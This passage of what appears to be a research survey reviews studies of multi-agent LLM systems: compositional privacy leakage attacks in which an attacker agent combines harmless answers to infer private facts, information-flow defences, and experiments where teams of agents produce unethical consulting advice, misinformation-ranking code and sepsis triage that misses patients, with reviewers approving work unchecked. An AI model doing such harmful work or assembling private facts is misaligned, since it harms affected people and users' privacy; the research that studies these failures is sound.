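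Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. The closure calculation is a standard form of logical inference from the 1970s, and security researchers have studied harmful combinations of permissions for decades. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) proves that the model is equivalent to a simple version of Datalog, an established language for reasoning with if-then rules. Spera has a commercial interest in the methods, since he works at Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers them.

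The closure shows everything a team could do, whether or not it ever does it, so it flags every team that can both read confidential files and send email. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), which analyses how permissions combine across a company's agents, treats each flagged team as a place to add approval steps or reduce permissions.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the data while the agent runs. Each piece of data carries a list of the places it may go, and anything made from several pieces may go only where all their lists allow. If a confidential report may go only to the finance team and a public template may go anywhere, a summary that uses both may go only to the finance team. This blocks the harmful combination without banning either tool. It works only for data movements that the monitoring software can detect, and it relies on correct tool descriptions.

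### Harmless answers that reveal a private fact

Information can combine in the same way as tools. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies compositional leakage, in which several agents' individually harmless answers together reveal a private fact. This resembles the intersection attack on the two hospitals' tables, except that the attacker asks questions instead of reading published data. In one of the paper's examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he may be worried about his heart.

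Patil and colleagues built 119 artificial scenarios in which no agent could answer the final question alone. Some combinations of the agents' information revealed something private, and others revealed something harmless. The attacker, an agent running on the open model Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for, so the results approximate the worst case. The defending agents ran on three models from 2025.

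They tested two main defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and refuses to answer if the answer would help complete a private inference. In the "collaborative consensus" defence, the agents share a record of all questions and answers and vote on each new question, and a single vote against answering blocks it. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of private facts that the attacker failed to infer, and the second is the share of harmless questions that the questioner could still resolve.

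| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1%, 68.9% | 34.1%, 65.9% | 70.5%, 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8%, 57.1% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 94.2%, 61.6% |
| Collaborative consensus | 86.5%, 70.2% | 89.9%, 69.7% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

The theory-of-mind defence protected far more private facts, but it reduced success on harmless questions by 12 points for Qwen3-32B, 13 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5. The consensus defence avoided this loss but requires every agent to share its history. Separate organisations may refuse to do this, and sharing creates a new record that an attacker could steal. When Patil and colleagues paired each private question with a harmless one, the best defence handled both correctly in only 61.8% of pairs.

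Both defences also gave the agents a list of the sensitive combinations, so someone had to know in advance what needed protecting, as with Spera's rules. Results for one model also don't reliably predict results for another. With only this list and a record of past questions, GPT-5 protected 92.1% of private facts with no loss on harmless questions, but Qwen3-32B protected 29.8%.

### Limits on leakage along a chain of agents

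A mathematical limit would not depend on how well a model spots an attack. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for one based on mutual information, the measure of average leakage used in PAC privacy. For two random quantities $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}\Pr[x,y]\,\log_2\frac{\Pr[x,y]}{\Pr[x]\Pr[y]} .$$

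The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero if they are independent, and 1 bit if $X$ is the result of a fair coin flip and $Y$ reveals it. A randomised response that is true 75% of the time gives about 0.19 bits of information on the flip.

In their model, agent $i$ receives the previous agent's output $O_{i-1}$, a task input $D_i$ and some private information $S_i$, and passes on an output $O_i$. Each agent limits what its output reveals about its own secret, so that $I(O_i;S_i)\le\varepsilon_i$. (Here $\varepsilon_i$ is an amount of information, not the DP parameter.) For $N$ agents with independent secrets, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri derive a limit on what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. The last agent's limit counts once, and the weight doubles with each step back along the chain:

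$$\varepsilon_N+2\varepsilon_{N-1}+4\varepsilon_{N-2}+\dots+2^{N-1}\varepsilon_1 .$$

If five agents each leak at most 0.1 bits, the limit on leakage for the whole chain is 3.1 bits, of which the first agent accounts for 1.6. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage grows exponentially along the chain and that early agents matter most.

But a large upper limit does not show that large leaks occur, and the same assumptions give a much smaller one. Let $G_i$ be the information that $O_i$ reveals about the first $i$ secrets. Then

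$$G_i=I(O_i;S_i)+I(O_i;S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}\mid S_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_i+G_{i-1}.$$

The first term is what the output reveals about the agent's own secret. The second is what it reveals about earlier secrets to someone who already knows $S_i$. Under the assumptions, the agent gets information about earlier secrets only from the previous output, so it cannot pass on more than that output contained. The limits therefore add up, to 0.5 bits for five agents, and an early agent's limit counts no more than a later one's.

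A more serious problem is that the paper's assumptions rarely hold. They implicitly require the agents' task inputs to be unrelated, but agents in a team usually see the same request or documents. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diagnoses. The first agent encrypts the diagnosis with a random key and passes on only the resulting code. The second agent has the same key, so it decodes the diagnosis and puts it in a letter. The code alone reveals nothing, and the letter reveals nothing about the second agent's own secret, such as the hospital's billing rules. Both agents therefore have a local leakage of zero, yet the letter reveals the diagnosis. No formula based only on the agents' separate limits can rule this out, just as with the shared random bit that defeats basic composition.

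Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained chains of two to five small language models with a penalty for local leakage. In a chain of five 7-billion-parameter Llama models answering medical questions, the penalty reduced the average estimated leakage from 1.05 to 0.14 and the success rate on harmless questions from 87% to 81%. Without the penalty, the average leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. They take this rise as evidence of amplification, but the average measures what each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret, not what the final output reveals about all the secrets. The estimates also come from neural networks trained to detect a dependence between outputs and secrets. A certifier cannot use them as upper limits, because a low value may only mean that the networks missed a dependence.

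### When agents disclose information in ordinary work

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured how private information spreads when nobody is trying to extract it. They used 485 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work, and tracked one protected value in each. They ran each scenario twice with different values, which gave 970 conversations of up to 20 turns. The counts below cover disclosures in messages between agents, final answers, logs and finished documents.

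| Turns | Conversations that first disclosed the value | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

Two thirds of the 311 first disclosures came within three turns, and Ogundoyin and Ikram found no sustained accumulation after that, which is evidence against leakage growing steadily in long conversations. Still, a test that stopped after ten turns would have missed 22% of the disclosures. The timing may also partly reflect the scripts that guided the conversations. Agents disclosed the value in 26% of turns that asked them to confirm a specific value, compared with less than 3% of other turns. The study tracked only one value per conversation, so it could not detect several facts building up into a larger disclosure.

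In a separate test that looked directly for compositional leakage, Ogundoyin and Ikram used a language model to check whether 172,949 pairs of agents had combined information that revealed a protected value neither agent had alone. The model flagged 503 pairs, and manual checks rejected all of them. This is compatible with the results of Patil and colleagues, who deliberately split each private fact among several agents and gave the attacker a plan for reassembling it. Ordinary tasks may seldom divide a secret this way. The pairs also came from only 485 scenarios, so they are far from independent, and larger groups of agents might learn more.

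Adding agents mattered mainly because it added recipients. Between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios had at least one unauthorised disclosure in every arrangement, but in teams of four to ten, the value reached an agent outside the original pair in 34% to 52% of scenarios. The leakage rate also depended heavily on the software that connected the agents. With the same tasks and model, it was 43% under AutoGen and 0.3% under Google's Agent Development Kit. A certificate for a team should therefore name the software and the arrangement as well as the agents.

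### When differential privacy could cover agents

DP could cover a team of agents if they reached personal data only through a gateway that answers with DP algorithms, such as noisy counts. Anything the agents did with those answers, including sharing and combining them, would be post-processing. A single privacy filter would have to count every agent's queries across all sessions, but running agents at the same time would use no extra budget. The total epsilon would hold however the agents cooperated, and nobody would need to list the harmful combinations in advance.

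In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe privacy accounting over a whole session as an open problem. They also found no framework that combines a differential privacy budget, access controls and protections for document retrieval into one guarantee.

Many tasks also require exact facts about one person. Noise that hides John's record from an observer also hides it from the agent that has to settle his insurance claim. Ogundoyin and Ikram included a DP method for numbers in their protective system, but they could test it only on artificial values because none of the protected values in their scenarios required it.

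If an agent reads exact records and writes about them, there is usually no known epsilon for its text, because the randomness in a language model's choice of words is not calibrated to hide one person's data. Without that randomness, the model always gives the same text for the same input, so if changing one person's record changes the text, no finite epsilon applies. Exact data can also bypass the gateway through an agent's memory, logs or tool calls, and memory may carry it into later sessions. DP also does not protect secrets that are not about one person, such as a company's confidential strategy.

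For exact facts, Lahjouji and Colaco favour information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it may go, as *ChainCaps* does. It is the only mechanism in their comparison that addresses both compositional leakage and inferences drawn over a whole session. Ogundoyin and Ikram's system applies a related idea by checking whether each recipient may see a value. It preserved 94.1% of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5% when software removed every sensitive value it detected. But it let through 29% of the values that should have been hidden, almost always because the software had not recognised them as sensitive.

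## Testing teams of individually aligned AI agents

A team of agents can keep every secret and use only permitted combinations of tools but still do harmful work. Developers try to prevent harm by training models to be aligned, that is, to behave as the developer intends, for instance by refusing to help with fraud. They mostly test this with one model and one user, so the results may not predict what several copies of the model do together.

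A direct way to test a team is to give the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents, all running on the same model. Since the model stays the same, a consistent difference in the results must come from how the work is organised. The tester has to measure usefulness as well as safety, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe.

### Consultants and programmers

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 12 tasks with five models. In ten tasks, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst emailed one another and produced a proposal for a consulting client. Each of these tasks resembled a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company, so the most profitable advice was often unethical. The other two tasks involved writing software. Language models from several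 providers graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, teams scored higher on business value, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals received nearly full marks for ethics. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points.

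In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. The bank noted that poorer households and some minority communities were especially profitable because they often refinanced or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested responsible lending instead. Its proposal scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed using low-income postcodes to find these customers and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. The team's proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

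Because model judges may give cautious wording higher scores, Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company followed each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model judges. The human ratings support the finding that single agents score higher than teams, though only one person rated each proposal and the raters were not ethics experts.

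Shen and colleagues propose two causes, based on the agents' transcripts. One is that dividing a task narrows what each agent thinks about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents responsible for financial projections or web searches did not. In a software task to build a news recommender, one agent wrote documentation that promised to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they looked like misinformation. Of this team's 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent.

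The other cause is poor coordination. Some agents ignored emails about ethical problems and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. Software reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a medical software task, but it stayed the same size in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails.

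### Nine agents with incompatible goals

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. Their basic software team has one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divides the task into eight modules and assigns one to each coder. The coders share files but cannot message one another.

In the medical task, the team writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs \$4,000 and discharging one costs \$500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000.

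These goals are incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least \$1,445 per patient. The agents therefore have to decide which goal to sacrifice.

The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. The basic team's score was 59.5 percentage points lower than a single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

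These results suggest that more capable models have larger gaps, but results from the news task suggest the opposite. In that task, the agents had to recommend 50 articles with many views and little misinformation, although the most viewed articles were mainly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. In ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, Opus 4.7 had some gap and the other models had smaller ones. A certifier therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

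### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to step in during an emergency if others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that something similar happens when every coder is responsible for one module and nobody for the whole program.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data ($T$), discovered that it was harming patients ($D$) and tried to fix it ($F$). With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program and discovered harm less often than single agents did. When teams discovered harm, they were also less likely to try to fix it.

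A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. It fits the equation

$$\text{safety score}=\text{effect of arrangement}+\text{effect of model}+aT+bD+cF,$$

where $T$, $D$ and $F$ are 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Without the last three terms, the single agent's average advantage in the sepsis task is 24.1 points. With them, it falls to 3.9 points, so the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the advantage falls only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, or by 16%, and this reduction is not statistically significant.

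Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but not for the news result. Even for sepsis, the analysis does not prove causation. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the arrangements, but the agents decided whether to test and fix the program. A more cautious agent might both test more and treat more patients. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final result when it labeled the transcripts, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation.

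### A safety lead and a written specification

The most reliable remedy combined two changes. The manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. Before dividing the work, the manager also wrote a safety specification for the complete system and gave it to every coder. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the basic team's safety score in the sepsis task.

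| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Specification only | Safety lead only | Lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead more often tested the whole program and fixed problems. The specification hardly changed these behaviours, but it seems to have made coders more cautious within their own modules. Like an assume-guarantee contract, the specification states what the system must achieve, but nothing proves that the modules achieve it.

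Group chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview but did not help Opus 4.6. Peer review was unreliable, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A likely reason is that a reviewer can reject one module but does not have to make the finished program safe. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

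With both changes, teams caught more sepsis cases than single agents did for four of the five models. Catching more cases is not necessarily better, because a program that treats everyone catches every case but costs \$4,000 per patient. In the news task, the two changes together brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. In the consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than the single agent, and adding a specification raised their scores further.

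### A measured tendency, not a broken guarantee

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default". This differs from the mathematical failures of fairness, where two advertisers can each satisfy an exact definition of fairness and provably violate it together. Nobody had proved that the single agents in these experiments would behave safely. The experiments show that a tendency measured in one agent may be weaker in a team. They give a certifier a difference in average scores, with a margin of error, for a particular model, task and arrangement.

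Both studies use the single agent as the standard, but its choice is not always the right one. In the sepsis task, it exceeds the budget to save patients, and that is easy to defend when a missed case is fatal. The right choice is less clear in other conflicts between safety and cost. The researchers also chose tasks in which such goals conflict, so the results do not measure how often teams cause harm in ordinary work.

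In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the scores for the two software tasks are the most objective, because the researchers ran each program on test data and counted the errors. The consulting scores depend on model judges. Two judges agreed closely, but both were Claude models and could share a bias. The analysis also had to exclude 124 of 150 single-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6 and prompts that stressed business goals, mainly because there was no proposal to score. If the missing proposals were refusals, the comparison understates the single agent's caution.

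Anthropic researchers took part in both studies, and all the clear gaps involve Anthropic's models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so it is unknown whether a safety lead would help teams built on other developers' models.

### The order in which agents speak

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept the agents the same and changed only how they were connected. Four agents, acting as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager, assessed 5,760 artificial loan applications. Each agent received the opinions of those before it, and the last one made the decision.

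With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible speaking orders. With a 70-billion-parameter version, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%. Approval rates were generally higher when the consumer advocate or the data scientist spoke first.

Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make such problems worse, but the range shrank from 59 to 22 points. Their better evidence is that the larger models' agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% for the small model. Agents can also agree because they independently reach the same view, but the 22-point range shows that the order still affected many decisions.

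The agents' order does not matter if they vote separately and another model makes the final decision. But with the small model, this arrangement approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. It would be useless to a lender, yet it would pass most tests of demographic parity because approval rates for two groups of equal size could differ by at most 3.4 points. The larger model approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Bajaj and colleagues focus on overall approval rates and do not report how the order changed the gaps between demographic groups.

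Other evidence on structure is mixed. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the teams were organised. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that denser and more competitive communication generally increased stereotyping. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, compared teams with a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. Hidden coordination changed the agents' private notes, but every team found at least one of three errors planted in a software specification, so the task was too easy to reveal any effect on their work.

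### Bias among interacting agents

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested 20 teams of three different models that debated predictions about people's income or credit risk. One of their measures of bias is the difference in accuracy between men and women. They compared two formats for the debate, and three of the income teams show how varied the results were:

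| Team | Each model alone | Team, in each debate format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first team was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. Across all the teams, debate slightly reduced bias in the median case on most measures, but in extreme cases it increased bias up to tenfold. Such ratios can exaggerate the harm, because even a small change can be a tenfold increase when a model starts with almost no bias. The differences in the table are also uncertain, because the income test covered only 488 people. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.04, although comparing systems on the same people reduces this error somewhat.

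In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made agents biased to see how their biases combined. The agents predicted which students would fail a mathematics course, and some had secret instructions to favour female students in borderline cases. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate for female students to the rise for male students. If the rate fell from 30% to 20% for female students and rose from 30% to 35% for male students, the effect would be 0.15.

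One of their systems combined a conventional statistical predictor with three language-model agents. One agent explained patterns in the data, one made predictions and one judged disputes. The system used the statistical prediction unless the agent's prediction disagreed with it, in which case the judge decided. The next table compares the sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone with the effect of biasing all three together.

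| Model | Sum of separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise cases in which the joint effect exceeds the sum, but this happened with only two of the five models, and only Gemini 3's excess is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty. That one case still shows that a certifier cannot treat the sum as an upper limit, the way it can with the epsilons of differential privacy. The excess can arise in this system because a biased judge has little influence when disputes are rare, but biased predictions create more disputes for it to decide.

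When only the predicting agent was biased, adding the statistical predictor and the judge reduced the average effect of that bias by 74%. Wu and colleagues instructed the agents to be biased, so their experiment shows how faults combine but does not show whether fair agents can form an unfair team.

### Safety instructions in different languages

Telling agents to behave ethically may have different effects in different languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents in a residence where an authority made increasingly coercive demands. The number of agents told to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people ranged from zero to ten across groups. Fukui scored each group with an index that rises with private monologue and sexual language and falls with protective language.

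Giving the instructions to all the agents instead of none lowered the average index from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but raised it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the instructions lowered the index in eight and raised it or had no effect in the other eight.

The index may not measure harm well, because it counts keywords and treats private reflection as a bad sign. When the authority demanded forced intimacy, fully instructed groups refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English, even though the instructions seemed to have backfired in Japanese when judged by the index. The instructions were also in English in every condition, so agents working in other languages received a prompt in two languages. Fukui later tested three model families and found that the instructions lowered the index in English for all three, while the Japanese result depended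 on the model.
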